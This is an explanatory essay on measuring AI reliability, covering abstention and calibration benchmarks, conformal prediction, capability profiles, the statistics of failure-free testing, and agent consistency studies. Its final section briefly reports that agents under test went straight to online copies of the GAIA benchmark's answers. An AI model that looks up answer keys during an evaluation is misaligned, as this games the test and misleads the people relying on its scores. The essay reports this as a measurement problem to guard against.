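Artificial Analysis built a benchmark on a similar principle, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It gave models 6,000 expert-level questions on subjects from law to software, without access to the web. One question, reprinted in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), asks in what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". The instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds. A model therefore gains on average by answering whenever it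 is more than 50% likely to be right, a threshold far too low for a hospital.

In November 2025, only 3 of the 36 models scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus at 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but gave wrong answers to about half the questions.

Scores then rose quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* with 33 in an update from around April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra later reached 44. In October, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) removed questions that had become too easy. That lowered most models' scores, but Gemini 4 Carbon still scored 54.

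Accuracy and the tendency to decline to answer have not improved together. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in the spring, at 57%, but its score of 20 implies that about 37% of its responses were wrong. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* notes that the model answered more questions correctly than its peers but was less likely to decline when it lacked the answer. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but ranked below Gemini 4 Carbon because it gave many more wrong answers.

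Artificial Analysis also publishes a *hallucination rate*, which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. The other figures in the table below are calculated from the published ones. The last column leaves out partly right answers.

| | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025 questions) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
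| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025 questions) | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (October 2026 questions) | 68% | 22% | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (October 2026 questions) | 59% | 5% | 11% | 7% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate was less than a third of GPT-5's, yet an answer from Haiku was about as likely to be wrong. Haiku declined far more questions, but it also answered far fewer correctly. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on the earlier questions, at 1%, presumably because it declined nearly everything it couldn't answer. Someone deciding whether to rely on an answer needs both the last column and the model's coverage.

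Gemini 4 Carbon's result is a large improvement on 2025 results. But the questions have short, fixed answers, so success on them doesn't show that a model would notice a mistake in a tax return.

### Estimating confidence in a single answer

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) did this with 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. It used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer given at 90% confidence has a squared difference of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

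Under this rule, an accurate model can do worse than random guessing. On questions with four options, someone who picks at random and reports 25% confidence scores about 0.19. A model that is right 70% of the time but always claims certainty scores a worse 0.30. Several models in *ConfidenceBench* did worse than a calibrated random guesser despite reasonable accuracy, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Larger models and longer reasoning generally helped, but newer models weren't always better. Two models beat the human tester, but this comparison is weak because there was only one tester.

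In repeated sampling, the developer asks the model the same question several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a warning. This doesn't depend on what the model reports about itself. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Kalai would have triggered the warning. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because a model can repeat the same mistake, as GPT-5.2 did with the car-wash question.

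A developer can also look inside the model. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's internal activity contains signals about whether its answer is right. A small classifier can learn to detect these signals, much as Tsiokos's classifier read the weights on a board from his network's internal state. This requires access to the model's internal numbers, which customers of commercial models usually lack. Because the classifier learns from past answers, it can also miss kinds of error that those answers didn't contain.

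### Guarantees that depend on familiar questions

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that turns a rough confidence signal into a guarantee. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A developer collects questions with known answers and gives each correct answer a score that is higher the less likely the model found it. With *n* questions and a tolerated failure rate of α, the cutoff is the score at position

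*(1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up*

counting from the smallest. With 99 questions and a failure rate of 10%, it is the 90th smallest score. For each new question, the system returns every candidate answer that scores no higher than the cutoff.

The guarantee holds because, if the new question comes from the same source as the old ones, its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It lands in the first 90 places 90% of the time, so the list contains the correct answer at least 90% of the time. This is true however bad the model is, though a bad model will produce long lists.

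A system could use these lists to decide when to abstain, answering only if the list has a single candidate. But the 90% applies to all questions, including those the system declines. Out of 100 questions, about 10 lists will lack the right answer. If only 20 lists have a single candidate, all 10 failures could be among them, in which case half the answers users see would be wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) therefore presents a method meant to control the error rate among the answers a system actually gives.

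Free text is also difficult because nobody can list every acceptable answer. If a system chooses from answers the model generates, and these include a correct one for only 80% of the old questions, no cutoff can guarantee 90%. Some methods accept any answer that seems equivalent in meaning, but this can let incomplete or misleading answers through, according to *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*.

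All of these guarantees require new questions to resemble the old ones. Formally, the questions must be *exchangeable*, which means that if someone shuffled the new question in among the old ones, no one could tell statistically which it was. The guarantees also hold only on average across questions, so if one question in a hundred involves reading a dial, a system can meet a 90% guarantee while misreading every dial.

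*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) relaxes the condition by giving more weight to old questions that resemble the new ones. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, its lists contained the right answer more reliably than the standard method's when the subject matter changed. But the method needs at least some old questions that are relevant to the new task.

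*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) reviews earlier research that found bigger models are not necessarily better calibrated on unfamiliar inputs.

With Bhatia's puzzle solver, for example, a rule that withheld every move below 95% confidence would have looked excellent on randomly chosen boards but let through the first wrong moves on the easiest boards.

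## Capability profiles and predicting results on new tasks

A developer can also try to predict failures without relying on the model's own confidence, by comparing what a task requires with how the model has performed on other tasks. A single overall score helps little with this, because a score of 80% on a mathematics test gives the same estimated chance of success for every question on the test, however easy or hard. A *capability profile* replaces the overall score with the model's level on each of several abilities or skills.

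A good profile could be more useful to a business than a small gain in accuracy. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, argue that a weaker system whose failures follow a pattern is easier to deploy than a stronger one whose failures don't. When failures follow a pattern, the firm can have people check the work where the system is likely to fail instead of checking everything.

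### Scoring a model against people

At Google DeepMind, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to put very different tasks on one scale. For each task they calculate

*score = (model's result − human average) / human standard deviation*

The standard deviation measures how much people's results vary. A score of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the average person, which is better than about 84% of people if results follow a bell curve. Capping scores at a limit such as 3 in either direction prevents one task on which a model is vastly better than people from dominating the index. The *jaggedness index* is the standard deviation of the capped scores. It is 0 if the model's capped score is the same on every task.

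They illustrate the method with AIME 2025, a mathematics competition scored out of 15, and ARC-AGI-1, the puzzle set that preceded ARC-AGI-2.

| | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 64.2% |
| Human standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: result | 13.20 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: score | 1.99 | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro: result | 14.25 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro: score | 2.29 | 0.47 |

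With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two scores. That gives 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer model is less jagged by this measure. Its mathematics improved a little and its puzzle solving improved a lot.

Part of that drop comes from the tests' maximum scores. A perfect result on AIME is only 2.50 standard deviations above the human average, so Gemini 3 Pro had almost no room left to improve in mathematics, and any progress on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles would narrow the gap. A perfect result on ARC-AGI-1 is only 1.57 standard deviations above average, so a model with perfect results on both tests would still have an index of 0.47.

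The index also depends on which people the model is compared with. The mathematics scores use an expert baseline, the people who sit AIME, while the puzzle scores use a more general one. With ordinary adults as the baseline for both, the two models might well have reached the cap of 3 in mathematics, which would have made their indexes 2.01 and 1.26.

The choice of tasks matters just as much. Adding nine more mathematics tests on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 would lower its index to below 0.9, although the model would be as weak at the puzzles as before. Morris and colleagues present the two tests only as an illustration and leave measuring real models to later work.

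They also discuss what a fuller list should contain. A list of cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, has a manageable ten to twenty entries, but a buyer can't easily tell what a low memory score means for tax work. Practical skills are easier to interpret, but there are far too many of them. One European catalogue has about 14,000. A list of the jobs people currently give to AI would interest policymakers, but it would keep changing as prices and habits changed.

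Even with an ideal list, the index would measure unevenness rather than predictability. A model could match the human average on every test, and so have an index of 0, while nobody could predict which questions it would miss. To predict its mistakes, a developer needs to know what makes a question hard for the model.

### Rating what a task demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, describe tasks and models on the same 18 scales. Eleven are general abilities, such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five are areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the task is and how long it would take a competent person, which correspond to McCoy's frequency effect and METR's task lengths. Each scale runs from 0, meaning the task doesn't need the ability, to 5 or more. A separate rating records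 how hard the answer is to guess.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on the scales, and the researchers ran 15 models on the same questions. To find a model's level on one scale, they kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher than the demand on that scale, then plotted the model's success rate against that demand. The success rate falls along an S-shaped curve as the demand rises, and the model's level is the demand at which it succeeds half the time, so a model with a level of 4 in logical reasoning fails about half the questions that demand a 4.

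Unlike accuracy, this level doesn't depend on the mix of easy and hard questions in the test. Llama-3.1-405B had a level of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If someone filled the test with copies of the hardest questions, the model's accuracy would drop below 40%, but its level would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each demand wouldn't change.

The scales can explain results that seem contradictory. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model, has widely varying scores on four benchmarks presented as tests of reasoning: 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard. The model's levels on three reasoning scales are between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question demands 2 or less on each scale, while OlymMATH Hard demands 4 or even 5. GPQA requires less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy but much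 more scientific knowledge, which small models tend to lack.

A benchmark's name can be a poor guide to what it measures. MedCalcBench is supposed to test medical calculation, but by Zhou and colleagues' criteria it mainly tests whether a model can search through the information it receives. A developer who lists that score under "medical calculation" in a capability profile may therefore be mislabeling it.

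### Working through a task

Suppose a letting agency wants a model to read a 12-page lease and calculate what a tenant owes after moving out five weeks early. The developer rates the task's demands and looks up the model's levels. All the figures below are invented, and the last column uses a simple S-shaped curve:

*chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5 × (level − demand)))*

This gives 50% when the model's level equals the demand.

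| | Task's demand | Model's level | Chance of success if this is the main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 4.5 | 98% |
| Logical reasoning | 2 | 4.3 | 97% |
| Attention and scanning | 3 | 4.0 | 82% |
| Applied knowledge, including law | 3 | 2.6 | 35% |

The model can easily do the sums but probably doesn't know enough tenancy law. If its weakest ability decides the outcome, it will succeed on about 35% of such leases. If the agency supplies the relevant law with each lease, the demand for legal knowledge might fall to 1, which would raise the chance of success in that row to 92%. Attention would then be the weakest ability, and the extra pages might weaken it further.

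This weakest-ability rule is probably too optimistic when several demands are close to the model's limits, because any one of them can cause a failure. The demands of OlymMATH Hard roughly equal the DeepSeek model's levels, so under the rule the model should solve about half of the problems, but it solves 13.3%.

Zhou and colleagues therefore get better predictions from an *assessor*, a separate program that learns from past results to predict whether a particular model will succeed. Their assessor is a *random forest*, which combines many simple decision trees. One tree might group the past questions that required at least level 3 in both legal knowledge and attention. If the model had answered 30 out of 100 of those correctly, the tree would predict a 30% chance of success on the lease, and the forest would average that figure with the other trees' predictions.

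### How accurate the predictions are

The researchers compared this assessor with two others that use the wording of the question instead of the ratings. One is also a random forest, but its input is a numerical summary of the words. The other is a small Llama model that they trained further to predict success from the text of each question.

They tested all three on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of the assessor's training, and on entire benchmarks left out of it. The table gives the chance that an assessor ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong. Guessing would give 50%, and so would using the model's average accuracy, which is the same for every question.

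| | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 84% | 81% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 84% | 79% | 69% |
| Summary of the words | 81% | 74% | 48% |

On familiar tasks, an assessor that reads the question predicts results as well as one that uses ratings of the question's demands. Ratings work better when the subject changes, presumably because a word that signalled a hard question in one benchmark may not signal one in another. Once the ratings exist, training the assessor for one model also takes only about four seconds on a laptop, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned Llama.

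The predicted probabilities were also well calibrated, differing from actual success rates by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks. The fine-tuned Llama was off by 4 and 12 points. A developer could therefore use the ratings to estimate how many of a thousand new tasks a model will get right. The ratings are much less reliable for deciding whether to trust the model with a particular task, because on new benchmarks the assessor ranks a task the model fails above one it gets right about a quarter of the time.

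The advantage of demand ratings was also much smaller for models that reason in steps before answering, as most leading models now do. Zhou and colleagues list the results for each model in a 2025 preprint with the same title. In predicting GPT-4o's results on new benchmarks, the ratings scored 83% and the fine-tuned Llama scored 74%. For o1, the scores were 71.0% and 70.4%. The advantage was less than five points for all six reasoning models.

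The researchers attribute the weaker predictions for new benchmarks, compared with familiar tasks, to a shortage of very hard questions. o1 answered 84% of all the questions correctly, so the assessor had few failures to learn from. They expect the gap to close once the questions cover more combinations of demands. This is plausible but still a hypothesis. Newer models would presumably fail even fewer of the existing questions.

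The two versions of the study also differ on how many scales a developer needs. According to the preprint, six scales are enough to predict about as well as the full set, but in the 2026 version no subset came close. If the preprint is right, the other scales are mainly useful for explaining failures.

Explaining a failure is harder than predicting it, because difficult questions tend to be difficult in several ways. Zhou and colleagues call their explanations causal, but a failure on a question that demands a lot of both logic and knowledge doesn't show which the model lacked. Better evidence would come from pairs of questions that differ in a single demand, like the couch and lamp questions Li and colleagues used to study the car-wash problem.

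### Profiles for workplace tasks

Prunty and colleagues adapted the method to ordinary jobs in August 2026. They considered it impractical to rate every piece of work people do, so they asked 410 employees what their work requires. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18, such as checking, researching and building rapport. For each chosen activity, the employee then designed a "robot helper" by dividing 100 points among the five mental capabilities it would need most.

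For AI, the researchers drew up their own list of 18 capabilities and tested six models from Google and OpenAI on about 19,500 questions. Two language models rated the demands of each question. The researchers dropped two capabilities because the raters disagreed about them, and merged the other 16 into eight because the same questions tended to demand several of them together.

A model's suitability for an activity is a weighted average of its levels on a logarithmic scale, with the employees' points as the weights. The average level of the six models was 4.02 for language and 1.99 for planning actions. If employees gave language 80 points and planning 20, a model with those levels would score

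*0.8 × 4.02 + 0.2 × 1.99 = 3.61*

This would be a fairly high score in the study, even if the activity always required more planning than the model could manage. The score only allows comparisons between models and activities. Prunty and colleagues stress that it is not a probability of success, because the employees rated how important each capability is, not how much of it the work demands.

All six models were strong in factual memory, language and social understanding, and weak in planning and in reasoning about objects. Employees also gave planning, memory and language the most weight in nearly every activity. As a result, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities and Gemini 3 Flash came second. A company choosing between these models would learn little more from the profiles than from one overall score.

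The profiles may be more useful for choosing where to try AI first. The researchers combined each activity's suitability for AI with its importance, and found that research, administration and data analysis were the most promising uses. Responses from employees at one company gave a different result, with communication and research the most promising. Problem solving and computer use were also important there, but current models still seemed poorly suited to them.

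So far, the main check on the method comes from simulations. The researchers created 20 artificial agents with known capability levels, generated their test results and tried to recover the levels from those results. The correlation between true and estimated levels ranged from 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the capability. But the simulation and the estimate shared an assumption about how far strength in one capability makes up for weakness in another, and that assumption may not hold for real tasks. The researchers recommend using the scores to choose which applications to pilot, not as a substitute for a pilot.

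### Where prediction breaks down

A profile can't reveal a weakness that it has no scale for. Zhou and colleagues' scales cover only text, which excludes images, robotics and most navigation. If the letting agency received its leases as photographs, the table would list the same demands, but the model might misread a date. The scales also have too few questions at the top. In Prunty and colleagues' tests, no question demanded the highest level of any merged capability, so the results can't show how a model would perform on work that does.

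The ratings can be wrong. Five people who rated a sample of Zhou and colleagues' questions agreed well with one another, and GPT-4o's ratings were close to their consensus. But the two language models in the workplace study barely agreed on how much a question demands attention and inhibitory control, one of the capabilities the researchers dropped. That is a serious gap, because inhibitory control normally includes ignoring distracting details, such as the short distance to the car wash.

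A profile also describes a model in one set-up, and customers often use the model in another. Prunty and colleagues tested models without tools and point out that added software can make up for a weakness, for example by keeping track of objects that the model would otherwise lose. The set-up can also make a model perform worse. The reasoning framework that solved the car-wash question in a short prompt usually failed in a long one, and an assessor trained only on short prompts would have no basis for predicting that failure.

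A new version of a model needs a new profile. Someone using Gemini 2.5 Pro's profile to predict how well its successor solves puzzles would have expected a score of about 41%, but the successor scored 75%. The demand ratings remain valid, but each assessor is trained on one model's results, so the developer has to run the new version on the test questions. Fewer questions may be enough. Zhou and colleagues obtained nearly the same profiles from a reduced set, and *Scales++* (2025) uses the same kind of ratings to choose which questions to keep.

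Failures are hardest to predict when they don't correspond to any human idea of difficulty. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people rely heavily on planning but AI systems may succeed by matching patterns, so rating what a task demands from a person can overstate or understate its difficulty for AI. A human rater would probably give nearly the same ratings to ciphers with shifts of 12 and 13, yet GPT-4 decoded one far better than the other. The scale for unusual tasks helps only if the rater knows how rare each shift is in the training text.

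Bhatia's puzzle solver is an even harder case because it failed on the boards that anyone would rate easiest. An assessor who compared its ability level with the demands of a nearly finished board would confidently predict success. The assessor could learn of the failure only if someone had already thought to test the solver on easy boards.

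## How much testing a claim of reliability needs

Developers who can't foresee a weakness have to find it by testing, and a test that finds no failures is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. A system that answers 300 out of 300 questions correctly may never fail on questions of that kind, but a system that fails on one question in 200 would also get a perfect score about 22% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out that failure rate.

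### What a clean test shows

Suppose a system has the same chance, *p*, of failing on every question, and one failure makes another no more likely. Its chance of getting through *n* questions without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would make the observed result less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives is

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

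After n trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials with no failures, the bound is about 1%, and a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 needs about 30,000 such trials. Statisticians call this a 95% bound because, whatever the true failure rate, the method gives a bound below it at most 5% of the time.

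One failure during the test raises the number of trials needed to support the same claim to about 47,000, and two failures raise it to about 63,000. Good systems will often fail at least once in a test this long.

| True failure rate | Chance of 30,000 trials without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 30,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 1 million | 97% |

A system that only just meets the developer's claim of reliability will rarely pass the test. To pass consistently, it must be many times more reliable than claimed.

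Running 30,000 trials is practical when a program can mark the answers, but not for most work that an expert has to mark. If an accountant needed an hour to mark each tax assignment, marking 30,000 of them would take about 15 working years. Surge AI's tax benchmark has 50 assignments, so even if a model passed them all, its developer could claim only that it fails less than about 6% of the time. A claim of about that strength is enough for many uses. For example, 60 trials without a failure are enough to show that a film recommender fails at most one time in 20.

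The trials also have to differ from one another. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, running 300 questions 100 times each produces 30,000 trials, but the bound is still 1%, as it would be if each question were run once.

A claim that has to hold in several domains separately needs many more trials. Suppose a legal assistant covers 50 areas of law, and its developer claims at most one failure in 10,000 in each. If the developer runs 30,000 trials without a failure, spread evenly, each area gets 600, which is only enough to support a claim of at most one failure in 200. Supporting the original claim in every area takes 30,000 failure-free trials per area, or 1.5 million in total.

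Even that is enough only if the developer requires a clean result in all 50 areas before releasing the system in any of them. If the developer instead releases the system in each area where the test was clean, and the system actually fails slightly more often than claimed in every area, two or three areas will pass by luck on average. To keep the chance of even one such mistake below 5%, the developer needs about 69,000 clean trials per area, or roughly 3.5 million in total. It needs fewer trials if results in one area predict results in another, as demand ratings sometimes allow, but the claim then depends on the prediction as well as the test.

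### Failure rates too low to measure

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a piece of software meets this target would take three billion hours without such an error. A thousand copies running day and night would need more than 340 years to complete those hours.

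Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing can't establish failure rates this low. They found that modeling how software improves as programmers fix its bugs still requires excessive testing. They reached the same conclusion about fault-tolerant software, which runs several separately written versions of a program and relies on them to fail independently.

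Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to safety*. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a company would have to drive its cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about the rate for American drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. One death during testing would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence of safety, since some of the comparisons they considered would require hundreds of billions of miles.

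Neither study shows that the software or the cars are dangerous. A developer who needs to make a reliability claim this strong has to add other kinds of evidence, such as a mathematical proof about part of the system or a separate mechanism that limits the harm from a failure.

### When the test differs from the job

All these calculations assume that the test contains the same mix of tasks as the job. Suppose a model fails on 1% of routine questions and 20% of unusual ones. If 90% of the test questions are routine, the model's error rate on the test is 2.9%. If only half the questions in actual use are routine, its error rate in use is 10.5%. A longer test with the same mix would only measure the 2.9% more precisely.

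*Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* summarizes a study in which Zora Z. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford matched the tasks in AI agent benchmarks with statistics on American jobs. The benchmarks focus mostly on software development, while most people's work is more varied.

The economist Joshua Gans (2026) models the consequences in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). He finds that a system does worse in use than on a benchmark exactly when the tasks an organization uses most are the ones the system handles worst. Simple arithmetic shows why. For each kind of task, take its share of actual use, subtract its share of the benchmark, and multiply by the error rate. The sum is the difference between the two overall rates. In the example, this is

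*(0.5 − 0.9) × 1% + (0.5 − 0.1) × 20% = 7.6 percentage points*

Even if a model is best at a firm's most common task, it will have a lower error rate at the firm than on the benchmark only if that task is more common at the firm than in the benchmark. If 80% of the firm's questions were routine, the model would mostly be doing the task it handles best, but its error rate would still be 4.8%, compared with 2.9% on the benchmark.

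The mismatch also affects which repairs seem worthwhile. Suppose a developer can either eliminate every error on routine questions or halve the error rate on unusual ones. On the benchmark, the two repairs look almost equally good, lowering the overall error rate by 0.9 and 1.0 percentage points. For the firm where half the questions are unusual, the first lowers it by 0.5 points and the second by 5.

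Gans therefore recommends that providers report performance by category so that customers can reweight the results to match their own mix of requests. A customer can estimate that mix fairly easily. Sorting 400 randomly chosen past requests into routine and unusual would usually give the shares to within five percentage points. If the customer knows the error rate for each category, it can use those shares to estimate its overall error rate to within about one point.

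### A model of hidden gaps

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) examines why users might encounter a system's weaknesses more often than its average quality suggests. This paper and Gans's NBER paper, both from January 2026, may be versions of one work, but their titles and abstracts differ, and the catalogue entry for the NBER paper doesn't list the other as a version.

The model makes four main assumptions:

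- Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together.
- The correct answer to each task is a number that follows a random walk along the line, so the answers to two tasks tend to differ more the further apart the tasks are.
- The system knows the answers at randomly scattered points and estimates the others by drawing a straight line between the nearest known points on either side.
- Users' tasks fall evenly along the line, and users can't see where the known points are.

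If a task lies between two known points, at distance *a* from one and *b* from the other, the expected squared error is *ab*/(*a* + *b*). This error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. It averages *X*/6 over a gap of length *X*.

A user's task is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one because long gaps cover more of the line. Gans compares this to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. With randomly scattered points, the gap around a user's task is on average twice as long as the average gap, and the expected error doubles too.

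Treating every gap as average can reverse a decision about whether to use the system. Suppose there are ten known points per unit of length. The expected error then appears to be about 0.017, but users actually experience about 0.033. In the model, a user gains 1 from a perfect answer and loses in proportion to the error, breaking even when the error equals their tolerance, *q*. A user with a tolerance of 0.025 would adopt the system based on the lower figure, then lose an average of 0.33 per task. If the same user could see the expected error on each task, they could avoid the system's weak spots. They would use it for about half their tasks and gain an average of 0.26 per task, counting the tasks they did without it.

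Adding knowledge makes errors smaller but leaves them just as uneven relative to the average. If engineers double the number of supports, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but a person crossing still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones. This assumes that new knowledge arrives at random. A developer who deliberately filled the longest gaps would do better. Spacing the original number of supports evenly would make every span 5 metres, and so the average span underfoot would also be 5 metres.

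In practice, users have to learn where a system is reliable by trying it. Gans models this with *Gaussian process regression*, a statistical method that uses each result to update the estimates for similar tasks. He finds that learning is slow when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks or when tasks differ in many ways. Ten trials can cover ten values of one feature, such as document length, but five features with ten values each have 100,000 combinations. Users who stop giving the system one kind of task may not notice when a later version can do it.

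Gans offers the model as a simplified explanation of how unevenness can mislead people, and doesn't estimate the size of the effect from data. Its most important assumption is that tasks fall evenly along the line. McCoy and colleagues found that language models do better on tasks that are common in their training text. If people also ask for those tasks most, users will meet long gaps less often than Gans's model implies, and a system could even do better in use than on a benchmark.

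### Are agents becoming more reliable?

A firm may also need to know whether an agent that completes a task today will complete it again tomorrow, or when a customer words the request differently. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve browsing the web and working with files, and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

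To measure consistency, the researchers ran each task five times and calculated

*outcome consistency = (2 × success rate − 1)²*

for each task, then averaged the results. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, because its behaviour doesn't vary. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent succeeds only 16.7% of the time but scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten of the others. A buyer therefore has to look at consistency and accuracy together. The full consistency measure also covers whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of computing each time.

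To test robustness, the researchers had GPT-4o reword each instruction in five ways. The score is the accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by the original accuracy, capped at 1, so a fall from 80% to 72% gives 0.9. The researchers also made tools return errors and changed the format of data. Most agents handled the tool errors and format changes well, but rewording noticeably lowered the accuracy of several models on GAIA. An agent that misreads a reworded GAIA question may run a very different web search, whereas the airline tasks allow fewer ways to go wrong.

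The predictability scores are based on confidence ratings from 0 to 100 that each agent gave after finishing a task. Newer models were better calibrated, but they were not consistently better at giving higher ratings to their successes than to their failures. The tracker's most accurate agent, which got 80% of tasks right, scored 0.54 on this ability, and guessing would score 0.5. Its ratings would be almost no help to a person deciding which answers to check.

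The researchers conclude that reliability has risen much more slowly than accuracy. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while the overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Gains on the airline tasks were larger.

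Part of the contrast arises because robustness, one component of the index, was already 0.92 for the least accurate agent and had little room to rise. The conclusion is more convincing for the ability to tell successes from failures, which remains well below its maximum. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness in the models' output wherever they could, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

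These measurements can reveal trends but can't show that an agent is reliable. By the rule of three, even an agent that completed all 26 airline tasks in every run could fail on up to about 11% of new tasks of the same kind.

Newer models are still inconsistent on hard tasks. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) tests whether agents can rebuild electronic circuits by experimenting on their pins. GPT-6 Astra passed both of two runs on 27.8% of the 18 tasks without guidance about the circuit's function, and on 38.9% with it. Claude Opus 5.5 passed both runs on 33.3% of tasks with or without guidance. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max had similar scores across runs only because they scored near zero.

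Failures often depend heavily on the task, as they did for GPT-5 on METR's tests. In an older τ-bench test described in *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt and 25% on all eight attempts. If it had an independent 61% chance of success on each attempt at every task, it would have completed only about 2% of tasks all eight times. A firm that identified the reliable 25% could use the agent for those tasks with more confidence, but eight successes on a task show only that the agent's failure rate on it is probably below about 31%.

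Agents can also vary in ways that a simple activity log doesn't show. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared repeated runs on identical requests. On a scale where 1 means identical behaviour, agents scored 0.87 for choosing the same tools in the same order but 0.69 for giving those tools the same inputs. A log that recorded only "issue refund" would look the same whether the agent refunded $50 or $500. In the Princeton tests, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violation.

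### When test evidence expires or misleads

A test result applies only to the model version tested. If a company replaces its model every three months and the test takes four, each result arrives after the tested model has been replaced. Even a better model can disrupt a system that relied on its predecessor's behaviour. Rabanser and colleagues found that, on the GAIA benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 was well calibrated while Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident. A firm that kept its old confidence threshold after upgrading would withhold more correct answers than it needed to.

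Comparing overall scores can also hide damage from an update. If a new version gains ten tasks and loses ten others, its score stays the same, but customers who depend on the lost tasks are worse off. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore uses repeated runs and paired statistical tests to detect changes on each task. A developer can compare an old version with a new one in the same way.

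Scores can be too high if a model saw the questions in training, as GPT-4 probably did with older programming problems. Agents with web access can also find answers during the test. A Princeton University team found many cases in which an agent went straight to an online copy of the answers to the GAIA benchmark. The answers were also in a file the agent could open. The team removed them from the file and blocked common online copies. Generating new variants of the tasks for every test would protect scores for longer, because old answers would no longer match.

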